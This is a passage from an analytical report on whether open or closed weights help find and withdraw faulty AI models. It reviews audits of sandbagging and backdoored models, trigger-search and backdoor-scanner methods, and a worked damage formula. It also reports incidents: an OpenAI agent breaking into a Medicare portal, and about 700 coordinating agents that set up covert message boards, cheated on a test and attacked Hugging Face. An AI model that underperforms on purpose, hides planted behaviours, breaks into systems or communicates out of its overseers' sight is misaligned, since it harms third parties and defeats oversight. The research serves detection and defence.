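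*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reported a much worse result. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally. The team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

The investigators had 160 person-hours and could read the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In a further 80-hour phase, they could also train the models and classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

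Training was nonetheless their most effective method. Training on a single correct answer brought both underperforming models up to full performance. Anyone with open weights can train a model this way, whereas customers of a closed model can do so only if the developer offers fine-tuning. But the same training sometimes improved the sound models too, so improvement did not prove a model had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to fool investigators may be harder to detect than models with accidental faults.

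Sheshadri and colleagues compared investigators' tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many texts for the suspect model to continue without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on average lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage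 points on the hardest group.

These results seem to suggest that weights add little, but the best tools may be unavailable to customers of a closed model. Sheshadri and colleagues call text continuation and prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, "black-box" tools because they don't look inside the model. But both require control over the exact text that enters the model. Anyone running open weights has that control, while a closed service can withhold it. Weights may therefore help investigators mainly by letting them question the model in ways a closed service may not allow.

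A model's written reasoning can also reveal a fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases. Audits without access to the models' internal activity succeeded more often when the model stated its bias in its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. The developer of a closed model can hide this reasoning from customers, but anyone running an open model can read all of it.

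Having more investigators also helps. Using ordinary chat, the AI investigator in *AuditBench* recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. At that rate, 40 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Real investigators are less independent, because people using the same tools tend to miss the same faults. Someone would also have to pick out the correct guess from the 400 that 40 attempts would produce, and perhaps only one would be right.

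### Searching for hidden triggers

Talking to a model is a poor way to find a fault that appears only in response to a rare trigger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can try every possible input. Investigators who see only the model's answers have to guess which inputs matter, and can easily miss a backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted backdoors and tested several ways of finding the triggers. The simplest method, which worked best, inserted each of about 24,000 words and word fragments into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the insertions by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three search methods that were more sophisticated never found it.

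Hughes and colleagues had an easier task than a real investigator would, because they had put the trigger on the list themselves and knew which behaviour to look for. The search also takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. Someone with open weights can run them all on their own machines, but a developer that keeps its weights closed might mistake the search for an attack and block it.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that planted them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of these examples, then ranks the suspicious phrases in them. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't always need the exact wording. Microsoft reports few false alarms on models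 of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor. It also needs the model's files, so a closed developer can use it but its customers can't.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. The researchers tested this on a model they had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Their ranking of suspicious topics scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.18. They had deliberately included some topics close to the triggers, which they expect any large collection of prompts to contain.

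Investigators who have the weights can use several additional methods, but Hughes and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reliably finds every backdoor. Accidental misalignment may have no trigger to find.

Investigators would also benefit from what Casper, Kolt and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Without studying the model itself, someone who can search the training data may find the material that caused a bad habit. The developer's own staff can search that data, but people who download an open model usually can't.

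### Records of actual use

A closed developer's usage records are especially valuable for finding rare faults. If a model misbehaves once in a million jobs, an outsider who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it misbehave. A developer with records of a billion jobs would have about a thousand examples. Hosts of an open model may keep records too, but each sees only its own customers' use, and nobody can monitor them all.

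Records are useful only if somebody recognises the fault in them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. The table gives the delays, using Information Age's dates in Australian Eastern time for everything except the public announcement, whose date comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

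| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
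| The prime minister announces the breach | 23 September, in New York | About 97 |

Outsiders could not have discovered this breach by studying the model's weights. They might have found that the model was inclined to get around restrictions, but the evidence of what it had done was in OpenAI's records and perhaps in the portal's logs. Even with those records, OpenAI may have taken nearly eight weeks to recognise the breach.

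OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, although it had disclosed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face within the month. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the company had taken "way too long". A closed developer often sees the evidence first and can decide when to tell anyone else. Outside researchers can't control when other researchers publish, so one reluctant company is less likely to delay news of a fault in an open model.

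The Medicare breach is only a rough guide to D, the time to discovery, for a model in service, because OpenAI was reviewing past experimental runs, which had no customers to report faults. Users would probably have noticed an obvious fault sooner, but they might never have noticed an agent accessing somebody else's server without authorisation.

### Getting a finding believed and acted on

An outsider who finds a fault still has to persuade people it is real. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for about 36 hours. Staff then spent four days confirming the vulnerability. If a warning from the developer takes that long to confirm, a warning from an unknown volunteer could easily take longer.

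False alarms make people slower to respond. The investigators in Taylor's game accused every sound model they examined, and a company that received many such reports would have good reason to doubt the next one. Open weights make a report easier to check, because anyone can run the same test on the same file. The developer of a closed model may have changed it by the time others try to reproduce the result.

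As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, tests of a closed service show how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage over testing bare weights, because when a company adds its own instructions and filters to an open model, a fault that researchers found in the weights alone may never appear, or may appear more often.

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that finding a flaw in software helps only if the flaw is then repaired. This is a bigger problem for an open model, because each holder has to install the repair.

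Publishing a finding can increase the danger while faulty copies remain in use. If researchers reveal the trigger for a backdoor, anyone can set off the hidden behaviour in copies whose holders missed the warning. Researchers may therefore do better to warn the main hosts privately first, as software security teams often do. This risk matters little for a habit such as flattery, which needs no secret trigger and which users are better off knowing about.

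### Outside access to closed models

A developer can let outsiders study its weights without publishing them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like but not copy the weights. They also propose secure research sites and legal agreements to prevent leaks. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, calls for secure access for independent third parties as part of developing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

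With this kind of access, outsiders could scan a closed model for triggers or test how it responds to further training, and the developer could still withdraw it. The developer could also show them training data and usage records, which people studying an open model seldom see. In principle, outsiders could therefore examine a closed model more thoroughly than an open one.

A developer that keeps its weights closed decides who may examine the model and on what terms. Casper, Kolt and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that publicly known outside audits of leading closed systems had mostly involved black-box access. A company worried about bad publicity might admit only a few investigators, or insist on approving what they publish. With open weights, people the developer would never have invited can also examine the model, and one of them may find the fault.

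### When earlier discovery outweighs harder recall

Suppose that a model would have the same number of users whether it was open or closed, and would do the same amount of harm each day until withdrawal. If it is closed, the harm lasts for D + W days, where D is the time to discovery and W the time to withdrawal. If it is open, these times are D′ and W′, and a share r of the copies then keeps running for another L days on average. Openness reduces the total harm if:

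(D + W) − (D′ + W′) > r × L

If withdrawal takes equally long in both cases, openness reduces harm when it brings discovery forward by more than r × L days, where r is the share of copies that remain and L is the average number of extra days they run. If a fifth of the copies remain, as in the earlier examples, discovery would have to come more than about 52 days earlier if their number halves every 180 days, or about nine days earlier if it halves every 30.

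Open weights cannot speed up the discovery of a fault by more days than a closed developer would have taken to find it. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery in about three days, so even immediate discovery would have saved only about three days, too few to offset nine days' worth of continued use. But if a closed developer would take a year to notice a fault and outsiders with the weights could find it in ten months, openness would save about 60 days, enough to justify it in both examples. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for faults that are hard to see in ordinary use but easier to find with the weights, especially if holders replace old models quickly.

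The case for openness is also stronger if a closed developer hesitates, because each day it delays after recognising the fault adds to W. If it waits two months while the holders of an open model act at once, the open model could do less harm in either example, even if the fault takes just as long to discover.

The condition works best for faults whose harm is proportional to use. If one surviving copy could do most of the damage, multiplying by the share r greatly understates the harm from failing to stop that copy.

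### Warnings for similar closed models

Research on an open model can also protect people who use closed ones. The underperforming models in Taylor's game and all 56 main models in *AuditBench* were built from Llama 3.3 70B. A closed developer can try the same methods on its own models. If researchers trace a fault in an open model to a particular kind of training data or reward signal, other developers who used something similar have reason to test for it.

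The inequality leaves this benefit out because it concerns people who use other models. The benefit is a good reason to have some capable open models, but it doesn't require the most widely used model to be open. Researchers may learn much the same thing from a smaller or older open model, with fewer people put at risk.

The warning may not apply to closed models, however. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned but did not reliably misalign most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. A closed developer that had relied on research into one of those open models might have concluded that such training was safe. Open models also tend to be some months behind, so a fault that comes with new abilities may reach users of a closed model before outsiders can look for it in an open one.

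## How far a dominant developer's failure spreads before withdrawal

A dominant developer's model does more work each day than any rival's, so a fault in it has more chances to do harm before anyone finds it. The harm also depends on whether copies misbehave in isolated cases or many misbehave at once.

### Why one developer's copies fail together

Instances of a closed model share the same weights, nearly the same instructions and the same update schedule, so a fault in any of these can affect every instance.

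A bank that asks one copy to check another's work therefore gets little protection, since both will tend to overlook the same things.

A faulty instruction can spread even faster than faulty weights. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late one Sunday in April 2025, it reduced the flattery for users everywhere, and a badly worded prompt would have spread just as quickly. Model updates also spread quickly. ChatGPT's users received the flattering GPT-4o within two days without choosing it, whereas a company that installs its own software can let others try a new version first.

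Copies with the same fault may misbehave all at once or at different times, depending on what triggers the fault. A model that invents results whenever a database is unavailable would do so at thousands of companies on the day a large cloud service failed, while one that flatters unhappy people would do so in separate conversations throughout the year.

Linking failures does not by itself increase the average harm. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. On average ten will fail, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, 30 in one year would be extremely unlikely. If a single fault causes them all, there is a 99% chance that no company fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Linked failures are worse if the companies would otherwise help each other. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients elsewhere, but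 not if a hundred hospitals in the region lose theirs at the same time.

### Users, requests and agents

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 500 million in April 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week.

The number of users is a rough guide to how many people a fault could affect. OpenAI runs several models behind ChatGPT, so a fault in one of them may not reach every user. A fault can also affect people who have never opened ChatGPT, such as the customers of a bank whose software uses the same model.

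The number of requests is a better guide to how often a fault will appear. If each of 1.2 billion people sent ten requests a week, a fault that appeared once in a million requests would appear 12,000 times a week. Most of the people affected would see it once and might take it for an ordinary mistake. At a rival with a hundredth of the use, the same fault would appear 120 times a week.

Agents are far fewer, but each can do much more. Anthropic's main internal platform runs roughly 30,000 agents at once. If each took one action a minute, they would take about 43 million a day, and people could read only a tiny fraction. Their permissions matter as much as their number. An agent that can only read documents may do little damage, while one working inside an AI company might alter the software that trains or monitors the next model.

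The best measure of spread therefore depends on the fault. The number of users is a reasonable measure for flattery and requests for insecure code, but for a model inclined to break into other people's computers, the number of agents and their permissions matter most.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty CrowdStrike update is a well-documented example, from ordinary software, of a fast rollback that left most of the damage in place. CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches for attacks on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent Windows machines a small update at 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new methods of attack, but the update made Windows crash.

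CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The crashed devices included machines at hospitals and airlines, which suffered major disruption. The number of copies that fail can therefore be a poor guide to the harm if the copies are in important places.

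Replacing the faulty file protected machines that had not yet received it. Some machines that had received it kept crashing before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers separate steps for these machines.

Customers got many systems working again within hours, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), but the rest took much longer. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows machines connected to Falcon was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. It reached about 99% on 29 July, within the normal weekly variation. Recovery took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as the rollback. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July was probably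 well above 3%.

A closed AI model would be easier to restore because it runs in data centres, where the developer can replace it without visiting customers' offices. But if agents have changed records or settings on customers' computers, each customer has to find and reverse the changes, much as CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own machines.

CrowdStrike's fault was also unusually easy to notice, since the computers stopped working. A misaligned model may keep producing work that looks good. If CrowdStrike's update had quietly damaged files for 40 days, the company could still have replaced the update in minutes, but customers would have had 40 days of damage to repair.

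Computer Weekly reports that the company based its decision to release the file partly on tests it had run in March, and TechTarget attributes the outage to a bug in the software that checked updates. Thousands of organisations were relying on the same checks. OpenAI's tests for GPT-4o had a similar gap, as none measured sycophancy. When customers depend on one supplier's tests, a fault those tests miss can reach every customer.

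### The attack on Hugging Face

In CrowdStrike's case the machines failed separately, each after receiving the same bad file, but AI agents can also influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face.

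The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. Most of the dates come from OpenAI.

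| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using the store as a message board, but the test continues |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store fail; OpenAI investigates, resets it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they will use to organise the attack |
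| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and starts to contain them |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version from that family |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, and many had already stopped the day before, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's shutdown may have prevented further attacks, but it came too late to reduce the damage from this one. Although OpenAI alone held the weights, it took six more days to find a version it had missed.

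The time to discovery, D, is hard to calculate because different people at OpenAI knew different things. The agents left their first notes 69 days before the company connected them with the attack. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board by late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise how important such communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

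#### How the copies worked together

About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others.

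A discovery by one agent could change what hundreds of others did. An agent found working passwords for Hugging Face and posted them where the others could use them. When it later showed that it could also read files on Hugging Face's machines, the number of agents taking part in the attack rose quickly. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in.

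Being copies may have made it easier for the agents to cooperate. Their messages were often extremely short, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of these results alone. If so, 700 agents in contact can do more than 700 times the harm of one. That would make a dominant developer's larger number of agents an even greater disadvantage. But 1,200 agents is not many for an AI company. If a developer with 30,000 agents lost nine-tenths of its business to rivals, it would still have 3,000, which is more than enough for an incident of this size.

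#### Why most copies did not join in

Although most of the attackers had the same weights, the great majority of the agents in the tests never used the message board. The difference seems to have come largely from the tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time were also more likely to use it. A fault can therefore be present in every copy but appear only in those under a certain kind of pressure, which makes it hard to find by testing a few copies on ordinary work.

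OpenAI erased the earlier messages when it reset the software store on 6 July, but this did not remove the cause of the behaviour, and agents built a new message board two days later. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and OpenAI thinks this probably made them more likely to do so again. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain control of the store. Stopping one model may therefore not be enough if another can still use what it left behind.

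#### How far the case applies to public models

OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the tests and never intended to release the main model. In later experiments, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than a factor of 100. If this result, which is OpenAI's own, holds for public use, a similar attack by customers' agents would be much less likely. But there could still be as many cases if a hundred times as many agents were running.

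The details of the agents' behaviour are less certain than the overall numbers. The records were so long that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack.

The incident also does not show whether agents from rival companies would cooperate as readily. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in even though they differed from the main model, so agents can cooperate without identical weights. But OpenAI trained both models and may have given them similar tendencies.

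### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists were arguing about shared faults long before companies used AI agents. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the risks of Microsoft's dominance in personal computing. They described the world's computers as a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop that one disease could destroy. Since most computers ran Windows, a self-spreading program that exploited one flaw could infect most of them. If computers ran a mixture of operating systems, the program would eventually reach machines that it couldn't infect because they didn't have the flaw.

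Critics replied that uniform systems are easier to patch. The supplier can write and test one repair for everyone, and technical staff only have to learn one system. A company with five operating systems has five sets of flaws to track and depends on five suppliers, some of which may be slow to fix them. It is less likely to lose all its computers at once, but more likely to have something broken at any given time.

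CrowdStrike's outage supports both sides. A single company could replace a bad file for all its customers in little more than an hour, which would have been impossible with thousands of suppliers. But it had sent out the bad file through the same distribution system. A fault can spread quickly through a uniform system for the same reason that the system is easy to patch.

Easy patching of a misaligned model limits only the harm that would come after the fault is discovered. The critics' reply is therefore stronger for a fault that people notice quickly and that does a little damage each day than for one that stays hidden or does most of its damage at once. The reply is also somewhat weaker for AI than for ordinary software, because retraining a model to remove one fault can make it worse at other things.

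Economists and computer scientists have since studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same system to make decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. Each organisation may have good reason to choose the same scoring system, yet society can be worse off than if they had all used less accurate but independent judgment. This helps explain how a model can become dominant even when every customer chooses sensibly. Each considers how well the model will work for it, and ignores that its choice slightly raises the risk of everyone failing together.

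Raghavan has since partly defended monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a quick comparison with farming proves little, that several common objections fail, and that the rest are not decisive. They doubt, for instance, that monoculture makes one person more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their examples concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan. A sudden failure of thousands of agents is a different problem, because the people harmed may all need the same replacement systems and technicians at once.

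### Whether different companies' models fail independently

Spreading use across several developers helps only if their models have different faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

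| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller AI company, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, even though neither company had announced any connection between them. A customer that switched from one to the other would have kept nearly all the same errors.

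Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the Helm questions accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study's estimates imply about 74% for two models both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. But on the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer or basic design made slightly more difference than accuracy did.

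If the Helm pattern also holds for newer models, the rival most capable of replacing a dominant model may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

#### What the agreement does in practice

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its system ranked highest. If all of them used one model with the same rankings, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If their choices were independent, about 0.3% would get none. When each employer used a model chosen at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none.

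Using different models was therefore much better than using one, but the results were still far from full independence. The remaining gap overstates the problem of shared errors, because some employers would have picked the same model by chance, and some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so that even good, independent judges would reject them.

Shared errors can also make faults harder to discover. Companies often use one AI model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models judging weaker models overestimated their accuracy, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistakes. The effect was larger when both models came from the same company or family. Checking with a rival's model should therefore help, but that model may still miss faults it shares with the one being checked.

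#### Errors and misalignment

All these results concern mistakes, which may spread differently from misaligned aims or habits. Two models can choose the same wrong answer simply because it looks plausible, so random guessing is a low baseline for judging their agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

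*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers share wrong answers more often than chance would predict for the particular pair. It warns that counting providers or model families can overstate a group of models' diversity.

Misalignment could also appear at several companies if they train their models in similar ways, for example by rewarding users' approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Developers also train models on one another's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of two other companies' models, Qwen and Llama. People have trained open models from five developers on text said to come from Claude Opus 4.5.

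But similar training does not always produce the same fault, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Having several developers is therefore likely to give some protection against a shared fault, though less than if their models failed independently.

### Many hosts running one open model

Ten hosts running the same open model provide much less protection against a fault in its weights than ten different models would. In Kim's study, two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Copies of a single file should agree at least as closely, apart from differences in how each host compresses and runs it.

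Hosts can still differ in other ways:

| Arrangement | Weights | Instructions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed developer | The same | Largely the same | Reach everyone at about the same time |
| Many hosts of one open model | The same | Each host writes its own | Each host decides when to install them |
| Several closed developers | Different, but training may overlap | Different | Each developer has its own schedule |

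These differences limit how far some faults spread. If one host writes a bad instruction, it affects only that host's customers. If the model's developer publishes a faulty new version, it doesn't affect hosts that have not yet installed it, just as CrowdStrike's bad file didn't affect computers that were switched off. But a host that is slow to install a faulty version may be equally slow to install the repair.

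Separate hosts might also make it harder for agents to organise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met through a store of software inside OpenAI, and agents at ten different companies would not share such a store. But they might find a meeting place on the internet. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, which agents at any host with internet access could reach.

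## Comparing the damage in the two cases, with numbers

The earlier condition for open weights to reduce harm through faster discovery applied only to models with the same number of users. A slightly longer formula covers a dominant closed developer running many more copies.

### The damage formula

Suppose a faulty model has N instances at work, each doing an amount of harm h per day. As before, D and W are the days to discovery and withdrawal, and a share r of the instances then runs for another L days on average. The total damage is:

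hN(D + W + rL)

The part in brackets is a number of days. It is how long all N instances would have to run to do the same damage, so "running time" is a convenient name for it. If a closed and an open model do the same harm per instance per day, the closed model does more damage in total when:

closed N ÷ open N > open running time ÷ closed running time

For example, if the open model runs for twice as long, the closed model does more damage only if it has more than twice as many instances.

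### A worked case

The figures in this case are illustrative. The closed developer takes 30 days to discover the fault and one day to withdraw the model, and no copies remain. The closed model's running time is therefore 31 days. Outsiders discover the open model's fault after 20 days, its holders take 10 days to act, and a fifth of the copies run for another year. Its running time is 20 + 10 + 0.2 × 365, or 103 days. The break-even ratio is 103 ÷ 31, or about 3.3.

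If each model has 100,000 instances, the open model does more than three times as much damage as the closed one. If the open model has only 25,000, it does about a sixth less damage than the closed one. But publishing the weights would not by itself reduce the number of instances to 25,000.

The break-even ratio changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the illustrative case | Closed running time (days) | Open running time (days) | Break-even ratio |
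|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 103 | 3.3 |
| Half of the open copies remain (r = 0.5) | 31 | 212.5 | 6.9 |
| The closed model's fault takes 90 days to discover | 91 | 103 | 1.1 |
| The closed developer takes 60 days to withdraw | 90 | 103 | 1.1 |
| The remaining open copies halve in number every 30 days (L ≈ 43) | 31 | 39 | 1.2 |

In the original case, about 97% of the closed model's damage occurs before discovery, while about 71% of the open model's damage comes from copies that survive the withdrawal. The result therefore depends mostly on how soon the closed developer finds the fault and how long the surviving open copies stay in use. Neither is well known. OpenAI took about three days to discover GPT-4o's flattery but perhaps 54 days to discover the Medicare breach.

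Setting r to zero for the closed model is also generous, because the developer may replace the faulty version with one that has the same fault. Suppose the developer rolls back to a version that does 80% as much harm, and takes another 90 days to notice. Those 90 days are equivalent to 72 days of the original's harm, which brings the running time to 103 days. The closed model then has no advantage left, even though every copy of the original version has stopped.

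### When harm is not constant

A new model usually gains users over time. If use of both models grows steadily from zero until discovery and then levels off, each does half as much damage before discovery as the formula gives. The running times fall to 16 and 93 days, and the break-even ratio rises to 5.8. Growth therefore favours the closed model, because most of its damage comes before discovery.

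The surviving open copies may also do more or less harm than the rest. If they do twice the average harm, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 5.7. If they do half the average, perhaps because holders who heard the warning kept the model only for low-risk jobs, the ratio falls to 2.1.

Harm may also rise faster or slower than the number of copies. Agents that work together, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did, may do more than twice the harm when their number doubles. If all the copies tend to find the same weakness in the same software, extra copies may add little. To allow for this, let the daily harm be proportional to the number of running instances raised to a power a. The surviving fraction r then does a fraction rᵃ of the original daily harm, and the break-even ratio becomes:

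[(open D + open W + rᵃL) ÷ (closed D + closed W)]^(1/a)

| How harm grows with the number of copies | Power a | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the copies do twice the harm | 0.5 | 39 |
| Twice the copies do twice the harm | 1 | 3.3 |
| Twice the copies do four times the harm | 2 | 1.2 |

When a is 2, the surviving fifth of the open copies does only a twenty-fifth of the original daily harm, so failing to stop them matters much less. The closed model then does more damage if it has just 20% more instances than the open one. At the opposite extreme, where a single copy can do as much harm as a million, the open model does harm for 395 days and the closed model for 31, regardless of how many instances each has.

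The formula doesn't work for a model that does nearly all its harm at a single moment, because withdrawal helps only if it comes before that moment.

### One developer or five

The formula covers what happens once a model turns out to be faulty. The number of developers also affects how often models turn out to be faulty and how many instances share each fault.

Suppose one closed developer runs every instance in use, and its model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault. Now suppose instead that five closed developers each run a fifth of the instances, and each model independently has a 10% chance of such a fault. In both cases a tenth of the instances are faulty on average, but the possible outcomes are quite different.

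| Share of instances that are faulty | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One-fifth | Cannot happen | 33% |
| Two-fifths | Cannot happen | 7.3% |
| More than half | 10% | 0.9% |

With five developers instead of one, the chance that at least one model is faulty rises from 10% to 41%, but the chance that more than half of all instances are faulty falls from 10% to about 0.9%.

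In this example, the single developer is safer only if one faulty model, accounting for a fifth of the instances, is enough to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because it can spread by itself. The single developer is then about four times safer, and each of the five would have to reduce its chance of a fault to about 2.1% to match it. If a catastrophe requires most instances to fail, as it might when hospitals and banks can normally cover for one another, five developers are nearly 12 times safer. They are also slightly safer if two-fifths of the instances are enough, with a chance of catastrophe of about 8% against 10%.

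When harm is proportional to use, the two arrangements do equal damage on average, provided discovery and withdrawal take equally long. But a small developer may take longer to discover a fault, because fewer people encounter it. Suppose people recognise a fault only after it has caused 1,000 incidents. If the single developer's model causes that many in 30 days, a model with a fifth of the use will take 150 days. Each faulty model then does the same damage before discovery, but five developers produce five times as many faulty models on average, so they do five times as much of this damage. This is less of a problem for faults that researchers can find by testing, without waiting for complaints.

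### Correlated faults

The five developers' models may not fail independently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many agents may run on a few similar models. Developers may also rely on the same safety methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that different techniques can fail for the same reason. A model that becomes deceptive early in training, for example, could defeat several at once. The paper is mainly about combining techniques as backups for one another, but five companies using the same techniques would have a similar problem.

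Suppose there is a 50% chance that the five models are linked, so that all are faulty or all are sound, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each model still has a 10% chance of a fault. The chance that at least one is faulty falls from 41% to about 25%, while the chance that more than half of the instances are faulty rises from 0.9% to 5.4%. If the models are always linked, both chances are 10%, as with one developer.

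Correlation removes much of the protection that having five developers gives against widespread failure. But it also makes a catastrophe less likely if a single faulty model would be enough to cause one, because the same number of faulty models is concentrated in fewer bad outcomes.

### Unequal developers

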